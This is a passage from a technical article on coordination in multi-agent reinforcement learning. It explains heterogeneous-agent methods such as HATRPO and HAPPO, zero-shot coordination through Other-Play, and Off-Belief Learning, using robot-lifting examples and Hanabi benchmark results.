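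These effects are large, but the paper gives little basis for judging them. It calls the test bed "a high-fidelity multi-agent environment" but does not name the simulator, describe the agents or state the number of runs. It also does not compare the method with a leader that always announces its next action, so the benefit may come from richer messages more than from predicting when to send them.

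Action agreement is also a poor measure of coordination. Seo and colleagues calculate it from how similar the agents' chosen actions are. This suits the lifting task but not the corridor, where two robots that keep switching lanes together would score 100%. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür counted it as conflict when household robots chose the same action on the same object, which the silent robots did 94% of the time. The joint return avoids this problem because it measures whether the actions worked together.

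Prediction takes more computation as the team grows. If every robot models every other, two robots need two models and ten robots need 90. Seo and colleagues suggest grouping agents to reduce this number, and acknowledge that the predictions would have to run within milliseconds.

### Assigning roles in advance

A simpler remedy is to leave the agents less to decide. If the designers tell both robots to lift after every leftward shift, the original state report is enough. The designers could also have the leader command both robots' movements, so that the follower's policy can no longer conflict with the leader's.

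But the leader would need the follower's force readings as well as its own. If a message took 50 milliseconds each way, the follower could respond to a slip in its hands only after a tenth of a second. If the link failed, the follower would have no instructions, whereas one with its own policy could at least try to keep its balance.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these trade-offs in teams of up to five coding agents. Each project had 20 subtasks. In some teams the researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand, while in others the agents chose their own and negotiated with their teammates. All the agents in a team ran on the same model.

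| Median result | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed relative to one agent** | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| **Failed tests** | 4 | 19 |
| **Extra wait for the slowest agent** | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The self-organising teams were typically slower than a single agent. Their members overwrote one another's files, started subtasks before the prerequisites were done, and spent whole rounds talking without finishing anything. Fixed assignments largely avoided this but made the team wait longer for its slowest member, because no other agent could take over its work. The researchers knew in advance which subtasks depended on which, and a designer without that knowledge might assign them badly.

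The teams with fixed assignments had no leader. A leader that makes decisions during the work adds costs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared ways of organising agents to forecast 100 events. Using a planner to divide each question among specialists cost $0.31 per question, while averaging three independent forecasts cost $0.10 and was about as accurate. But forecasting gives a leader little to coordinate, because one agent's forecast can't obstruct another's. On the 469 usable CooperBench tasks, where agents' edits can conflict, teams with a lead agent solved 74.4% and teams of equals solved 59.1%, although the two systems may have used different models.

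Assigning roles also requires someone with authority over every agent before the work begins. A company has that authority over its own fleet, but robots from rival manufacturers have no common designer, so their makers would first have to agree on who leads.

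## What does training unlike agents together solve?

A company that owns every robot in a team can also train the robots together before deploying them, so that they learn roles that fit together. Heterogeneous-agent learning is a family of methods for training agents this way when each has its own policy. During training, a central program records what all the agents do and uses that record to guide their learning. After training, each agent acts only on its own information.

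### When one shared policy is too restrictive

Many training methods give every agent a copy of the same neural network, which is called parameter sharing. The network often learns quickly because it learns from all the agents' experience. But the copies need inputs and outputs in the same format, and a wheeled robot with a camera and a humanoid with force sensors have different formats. Engineers can pad the shorter inputs and outputs with dummy entries, though a single network must then learn to control both bodies.

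Sharing can be costly even when the agents have identical bodies. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game for an even number of agents, *n*, who each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse. Any other combination earns 0. Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time. Now suppose they all share one policy, which chooses 0 with probability θ and takes no account of which half an agent is in. Each winning combination then has probability θⁿᐟ²(1 − θ)ⁿᐟ², so the expected reward is

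J(θ) = 2 · θⁿᐟ²(1 − θ)ⁿᐟ².

This is largest when θ = 1/2, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. Two agents can therefore earn at most half of the optimum, as in the corridor. Four can earn at most 12.5% of it, and ten about 0.2%.

A simple remedy is to add each agent's number to its observations, so that one network can learn a different action for each number. This removes the whole loss in this game. Zhong and colleagues argue that the remedy works less well when agents have different abilities, because a change to the network that helps one agent can spoil what another has learned.

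However, different behaviour doesn't always increase a team's reward. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) studies teams that divide their effort among several tasks. It proves that the curvature of the reward determines whether unlike agents can outperform identical ones. Suppose two robots each have one hour to divide between two jobs. If a job's score is the total time both robots spend on it, the team scores 2 whether each robot takes a different job or both divide their time identically. If a job's score is instead the longest time either robot spends on it, the team still scores 2 when each robot takes a different job, but only 1 when both divide their time identically.

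### Why simultaneous learning can fail

Giving each agent its own policy creates a new difficulty, because the policies have to change together. Suppose the leader always lifts and the follower always steps back. If both switch at the same time to their best response to the other's current policy, they swap actions and still earn 0, just as when two robots adopt each other's rules. If they switch again, they return to their original actions.

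The robots escape if they update one after the other. The leader switches to stepping back. When the follower then responds to the leader's new policy, its own policy already fits, so it changes nothing and the team earns 10.

The simultaneous updates that earlier led two robots to a shared convention worked because each step was small, but small steps can also leave the robots stuck without a convention. If the leader lifts 90% of the time and the follower 10%, the same updates move both toward 50%, where the expected payoff is only 5 and neither robot gains by changing alone. They stay there until chance gives them a common preference.

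Simultaneous updates can also make a team perform worse. In another game from Zhong and colleagues, two agents earn 0 if both choose 0, 2 if exactly one of them chooses 1, and −1 if both choose 1. Suppose each currently chooses 0 with probability 0.7, for an expected reward of 0.75. With such a partner, choosing 1 earns 1.1 on average and choosing 0 earns 0.6. Both agents therefore switch to 1, and the reward falls to −1. If one agent switches first and the other then responds, the second agent chooses 0 and they earn 2.

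### Dividing up the joint advantage

An agent that updates later in a sequence needs to know how good its actions are, given what the agents before it will now do. Heterogeneous-agent learning calculates this from the advantage of a joint action, which measures how much better the action is than the team's usual behaviour:

Adv(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the expected return from state *s* if every agent follows its current policy. Q(s, **a**) is the expected return if the agents first take the joint action **a** and then follow their current policies.

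Number the agents in the order in which they update. Let Qₘ(s, a₁, …, aₘ) be the expected return if the first *m* agents take the actions a₁ to aₘ and the others choose theirs from their current policies. With no actions fixed, Q₀(s) is just V(s). The advantage of agent *m*'s action, given the actions of the agents before it, is

Advₘ(s, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁, aₘ) = Qₘ(s, a₁, …, aₘ) − Qₘ₋₁(s, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁).

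The multi-agent advantage decomposition lemma states that these individual advantages add up to the advantage of the joint action. For the first *m* agents in any order,

Qₘ(s, a₁, …, aₘ) − V(s) = Σⱼ₌₁ᵐ Advⱼ(s, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁, aⱼ),

and when *m* is the whole team, the left side is Adv(s, **a**). The proof takes one line. Written out, the sum contains Q₁, Q₂ and so on up to Qₘ₋₁ once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two terms on the left remain.

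Suppose the leader currently lifts with probability 0.2 and the follower with probability 0.6. The expected payoff is 10 × (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 4.4, so lifting together has an advantage of 10 − 4.4 = 5.6. How this advantage divides between the two agents depends on who goes first.

| Order | Advantage of the first robot's lift | Advantage of the second robot's lift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
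| **Leader, then follower** | 6 − 4.4 = 1.6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 5.6 |
| **Follower, then leader** | 2 − 4.4 = −2.4 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5.6 |

If each agent in turn finds an action with a positive advantage, given the actions already chosen, the joint action is an improvement. The lemma doesn't require the team's reward to split into one share per agent. But in the example, if the follower goes first, lifting has an advantage of −2.4, so the follower has no reason to lift for the sake of the leader's later gain.

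### From an ideal procedure to HATRPO and HAPPO

Zhong and colleagues turn the lemma into a training procedure. Each round of the idealised version has four steps.

1. Calculate the advantage of every joint action in every state under the current policies.
2. Put the agents in a random order.
3. Let the first agent choose the policy with the highest expected advantage, minus a penalty for moving away from its current policy.
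4. Let each later agent do the same, assuming that the agents before it already follow their new policies.

In symbols, agent *m* chooses the new policy πₘ′ that maximises

E[Advₘ(s, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁, aₘ)] − C · D(πₘ, πₘ′).

The expectation is over states the team visits under its old policies, with states reached sooner weighted more heavily. The earlier agents' actions come from their new policies, and aₘ comes from πₘ′. D measures how much the agent's policy changes, as the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its old and new policies in any state. The constant C equals 4γε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any joint action.

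The penalty is needed because a large change of policy could take the team to states it rarely visited before, where the old calculation may be misleading. Two robots that make a single decision have no later states, so γ and C are both 0, and each can switch straight to its best response. In a long task with γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times ε, so the penalty would allow only tiny changes. Checking D in every state is also impractical.

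Two practical algorithms relax the penalty. Heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation (HATRPO) replaces the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence over sampled states. Each agent estimates the best direction in which to change its policy from the slope of its objective and the curvature of the divergence, then shortens the step if necessary until it meets the limit and improves the objective.

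Heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation (HAPPO) avoids the curvature calculation. One round goes as follows.

1. All the agents act with their current policies, and the program records the states, actions and rewards.
2. A central network helps estimate the advantage of each recorded joint action.
3. In a random order, the first agent makes its recorded actions more likely where the estimate is positive and less likely where it is negative.
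4. For each recorded action, the program divides the agent's new probability of taking it by the old one, and multiplies the advantage estimate by this ratio.
5. The next agent learns from the adjusted estimates, and so on until all the agents have updated. The team then collects new data.

The adjusted estimate for agent *m* is therefore

Mₘ(s, **a**) = Adv(s, **a**) × Πⱼ₌₁ᵐ⁻¹ πⱼ′(aⱼ | s) / πⱼ(aⱼ | s),

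and the agent maximises the average of

min[ rₘMₘ, clip(rₘ, 0.8, 1.2) · Mₘ ],

where rₘ is its own ratio of new to old probability. The clip function replaces a ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and one above 1.2 with 1.2, which removes the incentive for very large changes. (Designers can choose other bounds.)

For instance, if the leader raises its probability of lifting from 0.2 to 0.24, attempts in which it lifted count 1.2 times as much when the follower learns, and those in which it stepped back count 0.95 times as much. The follower can then adapt to the leader's new policy without the robots attempting more lifts. HATRPO uses the same adjustment.

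### What the guarantees cover

Zhong and colleagues proved that the joint return never falls from one round of the idealised procedure to the next: J(**π**ₖ₊₁) ≥ J(**π**ₖ), where *k* counts the rounds. Any agent can keep its old policy, which makes its term in the objective 0, so no term needs to be negative. The sum of these terms is a lower bound on the team's improvement, so the improvement can't be negative either.

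They also proved convergence to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise the joint return by changing its policy alone. The result applies to any joint policy that the training sequence keeps returning arbitrarily close to, provided every update order has a fixed, nonzero chance of occurring.

HATRPO and HAPPO drop the penalty these proofs rely on, and their designers first presented them as approximations. That was a weak basis for HAPPO, because researchers had found that clipping doesn't reliably keep successive policies close together. *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Feng and colleagues, 2022) supplied a more general theory. Each agent maximises its expected advantage minus a "drift", which can be any suitably smooth measure of policy change that is never negative and whose value and slope are both zero at the current policy. The agent may also have to stay within a neighbourhood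 of that policy. Under every algorithm of this form, the joint return never falls, and it converges to the return of a Nash equilibrium. HATRPO has this form, with zero drift and a neighbourhood set by its KL limit. HAPPO does too, because the effect of clipping is a valid drift.

Both guarantees therefore apply to the exact update rules of HATRPO and HAPPO as well as to the idealised procedure. They don't apply to an ordinary training run, where the return can fall because the algorithm estimates advantages from a limited sample and takes a few gradient steps instead of finding each agent's best policy.

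To keep the problem tractable, Zhong and colleagues also assume in their proofs that every agent sees the full state. In their experiments, agents with a partial view act on their current observation or use a network that remembers earlier ones. The theorems therefore don't cover robots that see different things and form different beliefs about the load, although training may still teach those robots to cooperate.

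### The 2023 experiments

Zhong and colleagues tested the methods on six sets of simulated tasks. They compared them mainly with multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), which updates all agents simultaneously and usually has them share one network.

The difference was clearest on a humanoid body with 17 agents controlling different parts. HAPPO learned to make it walk, while MAPPO failed completely. HAPPO also did better on five simpler bodies, but by smaller margins. A further test, on simulated football, included QMIX, which combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team. The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in a goal, averaged over six training runs.

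| Football task | HAPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass and shoot** | 96.9 | 94.9 | 8.1 |
| **Run, pass and shoot** | 77.3 | 76.8 | 8.1 |
| **Three against one** | 94.7 | 88.0 | 8.1 |
| **Easy counterattack** | 92.0 | 87.8 | 16.0 |
| **Hard counterattack** | 88.1 | 77.4 | 3.2 |

HAPPO's lead was largest in the hard counterattack, which has more players and more varied roles than the passing drills. Separate policies brought no clear benefit in the StarCraft combat game, where teams consist mostly of similar units. HAPPO had a lower median win rate than MAPPO on 10 of 15 maps, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. HATRPO beat HAPPO on 10 of the 15 maps.

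Most of these comparisons change two things at once, because MAPPO's agents share a network and update simultaneously. Tests with pairs of robotic hands come closer to isolating the effect of updating agents in sequence, since MAPPO also used separate networks there. HAPPO achieved higher rewards on all three of these tasks. In two walking tasks, HAPPO did worse either when its agents shared a network or when they updated in a fixed order.

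Updating the agents in turn added little training time in these tests. HAPPO took 8–9% longer than MAPPO to train for ten million steps on two of the simulated bodies.

### What later tests changed

Later comparisons have been less favourable. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 algorithms on tasks without opponents. HAPPO, the only one whose agents didn't share a network, scored 0 on six of seven foraging tasks, in which agents had to find food and collect it together. MAPPO scored above 0 on six of the seven. The other results varied greatly, as these average returns show.

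| Task | HAPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Overcooked, one small kitchen** | 0 | 280 |
| **Overcooked, a separate area for each cook** | 160 | 0.3 |
| **Small warehouse, four robots** | 9.7 | 4.1 |

HAPPO did better when the cooks had different areas, but its results varied so much between runs that this is weak evidence. The researchers mostly used settings from earlier work with little tuning, which may have hurt some algorithms more than others. HAPPO also took roughly 1.5 to 4 times as long to train as MAPPO, depending on the benchmark, so the small increase in training time in the 2023 tests does not hold everywhere.

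*Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports win rates of 45% for HAPPO and 93% for MAPPO on a StarCraft map with mixed units. Zhong and colleagues had reported 89% and 94% on the same map. The gap between the two HAPPO results is so large that they must depend heavily on how researchers implement and tune it, or on how long they train it.

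Yu and colleagues also found a problem with having similar agents share a network while different kinds of agent use separate ones. Suppose robots 1 and 3 share a network and update in numerical order. Updating robot 1 also changes robot 3 before its turn, which corrupts the ratios of new to old probabilities. When HAPPO's agents shared networks this way, they learned faster at first but then did worse, with large swings in their win rate. A replacement that doesn't use those ratios won 65% of battles on the largest map, compared with 15% for HAPPO with separate networks and 2% for MAPPO.

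*Unreal-MAP* (2025), a platform for large simulated teams, also produced mixed results. HAPPO did worse than MAPPO on all four tasks in one group, and sharing a network generally helped. HATRPO was too slow to produce results with 100 agents, but it did best in games between several teams, where MAPPO did poorly.

HAPPO multiplies the agents' ratios together, which can cause problems in large teams even when every agent has its own network. If each of 16 agents makes its recorded action 20% more likely, the last of 17 agents learns from an advantage estimate multiplied by 1.2¹⁶, or about 18. If each makes its action 20% less likely, the multiplier is about 0.03. Le and Ta (2026) proved in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* that the variance of these estimates can grow exponentially with the number of agents. In the 17-agent humanoid, the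 variance rose to more than a million times its normal level. High variance doesn't always prevent learning, since HAPPO had trained the same humanoid to walk in 2023.

Le and Ta address this by capping the product of the earlier agents' ratios at 1. The cap makes the estimates slightly wrong on average but much steadier, and the idealised version still converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Capped HAPPO did better than the original in most of their tests and avoided the original's instability on a StarCraft map with 27 agents. Unlike Zhong and colleagues, they found little difference between fixed and random update orders.

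HATRPO is inefficient in a different way because it allows every agent the same amount of change per round. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) allows the same total change but divides it according to how much each agent's change is likely to help, and its agents learned faster.

These results support separate policies for teams whose members have very different jobs, but they don't make HAPPO a better default than MAPPO. When agents are similar, sharing a network lets each learn from the others' experience, which can outweigh the lost flexibility. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits MAPPO with strong stability and treats HATRPO and HAPPO as useful reminders that training a team takes more than applying a single-agent method to each member.

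### What joint training leaves unsolved

If one company trains the leader and the follower together, the lift can succeed even though the robots still have different sensors, bodies and policies, because each has learned how to respond given how the other responds.

Agents trained together may still settle on a poor convention. Suppose two robots earn 10 if they lift together, 6 if they step back together, and 0 if their actions don't match. If both always step back, either one would lower the return from 6 to 0 by lifting alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, so they will never leave it if they update one at a time. A robot would switch to lifting only if the other already lifted more than 37.5% of the time.

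According to Le and Ta, nobody yet knows whether this kind of training can reach the best joint policy when agents choose their actions independently. It can if each agent sees what earlier agents chose before it acts, and if the networks are powerful enough. The follower could then see that the leader had chosen to lift, and lift too. But the agents must then communicate during every decision, which brings back the delays and lost messages that separate policies were meant to avoid.

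Rewarding agents for some randomness changes the result without removing the problem. The method in *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(expected return/α), so a higher α means more randomness. In the robots' original task with α = 2, either convention remains possible, with both robots lifting 99.3% of the time or both stepping back 99.3% of the time.

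Even the random update order can decide which convention a team learns. Suppose the leader starts by lifting and the follower by stepping back. If the leader updates first, both end up stepping back, and if the follower updates first, both end up lifting. Two runs of the same method from the same starting point can therefore produce robots that fail when an engineer pairs a leader from one run with a follower from the other. The benchmarks above couldn't detect this because they scored agents only with their training partners.

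New members raise a similar difficulty. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Scalable Collaboration* that a robot added to a HAPPO team has no trained policy, because each network belongs to a particular member. Their method shares most of the network among agents and generates one small layer for each agent from that agent's observations, so a newcomer can take on a role without further training. The newcomer still has to run the team's shared network, which a robot from another manufacturer would not have.

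Agents with different sensors may also need help relating their observations. Justus (2026, *Grounded Communication Policies in Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*) gives the example of one agent that perceives colour and another that perceives shape. To fetch the same object, they must establish that "the red one" and "the round one" refer to the same thing. Justus proposes training a separate communication policy to build this common ground, but has not yet published results. Joint training can teach a particular pair to connect their descriptions, but it doesn't ensure that either agent could do so with a new partner.

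Separate updates after deployment can break coordination between agents that trained together. If one manufacturer changes its robot's response, the lift fails. If both manufacturers then update their robots overnight, each to suit the other's current robot, the robots swap actions and the lift still fails. Updating in turn would solve this, but each manufacturer would need access to the other's latest policy or a robot that runs it.

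## Can designers agree on a training rule that makes strangers compatible?

Rival manufacturers may refuse to share their robots' policies and still agree on how to train them. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a training agreement that is enough for the robots to work together. The designers can agree on a general learning rule, such as "train with method M", but not on a policy for the particular task, such as "lift whenever the load shifts left". Each designer then independently uses the rule to train a whole simulated team and keeps one member. These agents meet for a single episode, with no time to practise together or update their policies.

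Hu and colleagues posed the problem in 2020 and gave the example of self-driving cars from several firms, which meet every day in unfamiliar traffic situations.

### The lever that pays less

Their simplest illustration is a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they earn 1 if they choose the same lever and 0 if they don't. The levers have no names or positions that both strangers know, so they can't use a rule like "pull the leftmost". Each can only pick at random, so they match with probability 1/10 and the expected payoff is 0.1.

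Now suppose one of the levers gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. If the strangers ignore it and pick at random among the other nine, their expected reward is 1/9, or about 0.11. But the 0.9 lever is the only one they can identify from a description of the game. If both strangers realize this, they both pull it and get 0.9.

Self-play would never find this solution, because two agents that learn together can always earn more by settling on a lever that pays 1. In 30 training runs, self-play agents earned 1 with the partners they trained with and almost nothing with partners from other runs. Agents trained with Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, earned 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

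### Training with a relabelled partner

Other-Play relies on the symmetries of a task. A symmetry, φ, is a way of renaming the states, actions and observations that leaves the workings of the task unchanged. In the notation of the Dec-POMDP, it must satisfy

T(φ(s), φ(**a**), φ(s′)) = T(s, **a**, s′)

R(φ(s), φ(**a**)) = R(s, **a**)

O(φ(**a**), φ(s′), φ(**o**)) = O(**a**, s′, **o**)

in every case, and the starting probabilities must stay the same too. Swapping two levers that pay 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever isn't. In a square room with the goal at its centre, mirroring the room is a symmetry if the commands "left" and "right" also trade places. Hanabi has the 120 rearrangements of its colours.

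A relabelled policy, φ(π), behaves like π under the new names. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest return J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises

J_OP(**π**) = E_φ[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

the average return when the partner's policy undergoes a relabelling drawn at random from all the task's symmetries, including the one that changes nothing.

For example, in the game where the robots can also set the load down, swapping "lift" and "step back" leaves the payoffs unchanged. A robot that lifts therefore gets 2 half the time, when its partner also lifts, and −2 the other half, when its partner steps back, for an average of 0. A robot that sets the load down gets 1 either way, so Other-Play selects that move.

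In the original task, which has only lifting and stepping back, every joint policy has a J_OP of 5, so the method can't help. If a small physical difference reduced the reward for stepping back together from 10 to 9, the swap would no longer be a symmetry, and maximising J_OP would lead every designer to lifting.

The method is easy to add to existing training programs. At the start of each practice game, the program picks a random relabelling for each agent separately, so one Hanabi player's red may be the other's blue. The agents can then learn with any self-play algorithm.

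Hu and colleagues also argue that designers have no reason to abandon the rule once they have agreed on it.

1. Relabelling both agents' policies in the same way never changes their return.
2. It follows that relabelling one partner at random gives the same average return as relabelling each of them at random and independently.
3. Designers who share no names for actions are in exactly this position. Whatever policy a learning rule favours, each designer is equally likely to end up with any relabelled version of it.
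4. The return they can expect from a shared rule is therefore the J_OP of the policy it produces, and Other-Play makes that as high as possible.

If both designers use Other-Play, neither can raise the return by switching to another learning rule, and no other equilibrium between learning rules gives a higher return. The argument depends on the designers knowing the task's symmetries and sharing no labels. It also depends on an unstated assumption that there is only one best policy.

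### When two policies tie

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a game in which that last assumption fails. Two agents play two rounds, and in each round both choose between the same two identical levers. They gain 1 point when their choices match and lose 1 when they don't. After the first round, each agent sees which lever the other pulled.

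In the first round, the agents guess and have an even chance of matching, so their expected score is 0. If they match, they have a lever that both can single out, and they can be sure of matching again if both repeat it or both switch to the other one. If they miss, they have to guess again. Repeating and switching each have an expected total of 0.5 over the whole game, and both maximise J_OP. But when an agent that repeats meets one that switches, they miss in the second round every time they matched in the first, and the expected total is −0.5. Some Other-Play runs learned to repeat, and others learned to switch.

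Treutlein and colleagues repaired the rule by adding a tie-breaker. Each designer trains several policies, scores them with a fixed function and keeps the highest scorer. They proved that this restores the equilibrium result, and in two small games it brought cross-play close to the best possible level. However, their scoring function was a neural network with random weights, which every designer had to generate from the same seed, and designers who can agree on a seed could almost as easily agree on which lever to pull.

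Treutlein and colleagues draw the same conclusion and propose a stricter version of the problem, in which designers may share high-level ideas but not seeds, parameters or code. "Repeat what worked" would pass as such an idea. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. (Language models can work from ideas in written form, and in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* a critic checks each policy that a model writes against a shared document.)

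### What Other-Play gained in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the two groups of Hanabi agents whose cross-play scores had fallen so far below their self-play scores.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Simplified Action Decoder** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **The same, with Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **Decoder that also predicts its own cards** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
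| **The same, with Other-Play** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The gains came with almost no loss in self-play scores, and they carried over to people. The 20 board game club members who had averaged 9.15 points with a self-play agent averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 85% with the self-play agent. Across 20 matched decks, the Other-Play agent did better on 15, tied on 2 and did worse on 3.

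The remaining gap has at least two possible causes. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that ties between equally good policies are one. Another is that Other-Play doesn't rule out conventions that treat all colours alike. For example, one agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are renamed. Agents with the simplest networks were almost perfectly compatible, while those with larger networks developed more varied strategies.

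Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, build the symmetries into the network instead of teaching them by relabelling the game during training. Their method improved cross-play in Hanabi further, and it also works on policies that are already trained.

### Off-Belief Learning

The fifth-card code works only because the receiver draws a conclusion from the sender's choice of hint. Off-Belief Learning, which Hu and colleagues published in 2021, controls that conclusion. An agent interprets all past actions as if a fixed base policy, π₀, had chosen them. It plans ahead assuming everyone will follow π₁, the policy it is learning. If π₀ picks moves at random, a hint conveys only its literal content.

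After a history *h*, the agent chooses its action as follows.

1. It calculates how probable each possible state of the game is, given *h* and the assumption that π₀ chose every earlier action.
2. For each available action *a*, it calculates Q(h, a), the expected return if it takes *a* now and all players follow π₁ from then on.
3. It selects *a* with a probability proportional to exp(Q(h, a)/T). The lower the temperature T, the more reliably it picks the best action.

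Hu and colleagues proved that exactly one such π₁ exists for any base policy and any temperature above 0. In a game where players take turns, this can be shown by working backward. No actions follow the last turn, and beliefs depend only on π₀, so the value of every action on that turn is fixed, and those values determine the policy. The policy on the last turn then determines the policy on the turn before, and so on back to the first. Self-play has no such starting point, because the meaning of a hint depends on the sender's policy, while the sender's best policy depends on what the hint will mean to the receiver. Many conventions can satisfy both conditions.

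Two designers who use the same π₀ and T will therefore arrive at the same policy, at least if their training converges, and their robots will coordinate as if they had trained together. Neither designer needs a list of symmetries. The theory also limits how much the team can lose compared with the base policy:

J(π₁) ≥ J(π₀) − t_max · T/e,

where t_max is the largest possible number of turns and e is about 2.718. The possible loss vanishes as T approaches 0.

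With a random base policy and a very low temperature, π₁ becomes an optimal grounded policy. A grounded policy relies on what the rules guarantee and draws no conclusions from a partner's choices. Grounded agents can still inform each other on purpose. In one small game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. She can switch a light on or leave it off without affecting the reward, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, which reduces the reward by 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. A correct guess adds 10, a wrong guess subtracts 10, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5.

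Self-play agents used the light as a code and earned 10 with partners who shared it, but −10 with partners who had the opposite code. Off-Belief Learning agents expected Bob to make good use of what he saw, so they removed the barrier and earned 5 with every partner. In an older method, agents also assume that their partner's *future* moves will be random, which led Alice to end the game for a reward of 1.

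The uniqueness theorem doesn't cover robots that move simultaneously. If a task has only one such decision, there are no past actions to interpret, so Off-Belief Learning is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest putting the moves in an artificial order, in which a leader moves first and a follower chooses without seeing the leader's move. The follower then assumes that π₀ chose the leader's move. If π₀ is an even coin flip, lifting and stepping back are both worth 5 to the follower, so it chooses at random and the team averages 5. But if lifting together earns a reward of 10 and stepping back together earns only 6, lifting is worth 5 to the follower and stepping back is worth 3, so it lifts. The leader expects this and lifts too. The method can therefore avoid the worse convention, where joint training could get stuck, provided the rewards differ. Designers could also break an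 exact tie by agreeing on a π₀ that lifts 60% of the time, but that agreement would be specific to the task.

### Bringing conventions back in steps

The policy from one round of Off-Belief Learning can serve as the base policy for the next. Level 1 uses random play as its base policy. Level 2 interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had chosen them, so it assumes a partner's hints are useful. If the partner passes up an obviously good move, level 2 may infer that the move was worse than it looked. Level 3 builds on level 2, and so on. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column shows scores with a partner trained to imitate people's moves in online games.

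| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With imitator of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other-Play** | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| **Off-Belief Learning, level 1** | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| **Level 2** | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| **Level 3** | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| **Level 4** | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 score of 20.92 measures how well a team can play Hanabi without conventions. These agents knew both the colour and rank of over 60% of the cards they played. Conventions add about three points to the score, and by level 4 agents from separate runs share almost all of that benefit.

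Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how much the agents at each level infer. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, introduced the measure that Fukushima and Puphal later used, the calculated failure rate of plays minus the actual one:

convention gap = (1/N) Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − yᵢ).

Here p̂ᵢ is the probability that play *i* fails, given the literal content and the cards in view, yᵢ is 1 if it failed and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of plays. They proved that over many games the gap approaches zero if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only what the game has shown. A partner who simply likes to point out playable cards would also produce a positive gap, so a positive gap doesn't prove that there is a convention.

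The gap rose with each level, from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. By the literal calculation, the cards that level 1 agents played had a 7.8% chance of failing, compared with 24.1% for level 5 agents, yet the level 5 agents failed less often.

In October, Fukushima and Puphal traced about three-quarters of the level 5 gap to one situation, where a player plays a card right after a partner reveals its colour. By the literal calculation, 41.1% of those plays should have failed, but only 0.8% did. The agents had in effect arrived at the rule that a colour hint marks a playable card, as in the green-card example. Nobody had to choose this convention arbitrarily, because agents at each level could build on the behaviour of those one level below.

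The gap was larger still in games between people, at 26 points. Most of the difference came from a technique in which a player hints about one card to get the partner to play another. People made such plays after colour hints nearly ten times as often as level 5 agents, with a gap of 61 points against 14. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a hierarchy built on a fixed base policy may be unable to express this kind of hint. A larger gap doesn't mean better play, since level 5 agents had an average score of 24.16 and people 18.52.

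### Different code, same rule

Almost all of these cross-play scores come from one team's program, run with different random seeds, but rival manufacturers would each write their own program. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested whether this difference matters for Other-Play, using Yokai, a cooperative card game that researchers have proposed as an alternative to Hanabi.

They made 22 versions of the training program by varying details that a written description of the method might leave open, such as the type and depth of the network, its starting weights, the learning-rate schedule and the discount factor. Training each version with eight seeds gave 176 policies. Half of the versions played too poorly with their own partners to be informative, which left 11. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from other runs of the same version (95% confidence interval 4.61–5.17) and 4.85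 with partners from other versions. The 95% confidence interval for the second average, 4.75–4.94, lies within the first.

This supports the usual practice of varying only the seed, but only for one game, one learning rule and one underlying algorithm (independent PPO). One team also wrote all the versions, so the test did not cover cases where independent programmers might misread the description of the method or disagree about which symmetries the task has.

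### Doing without a list of symmetries

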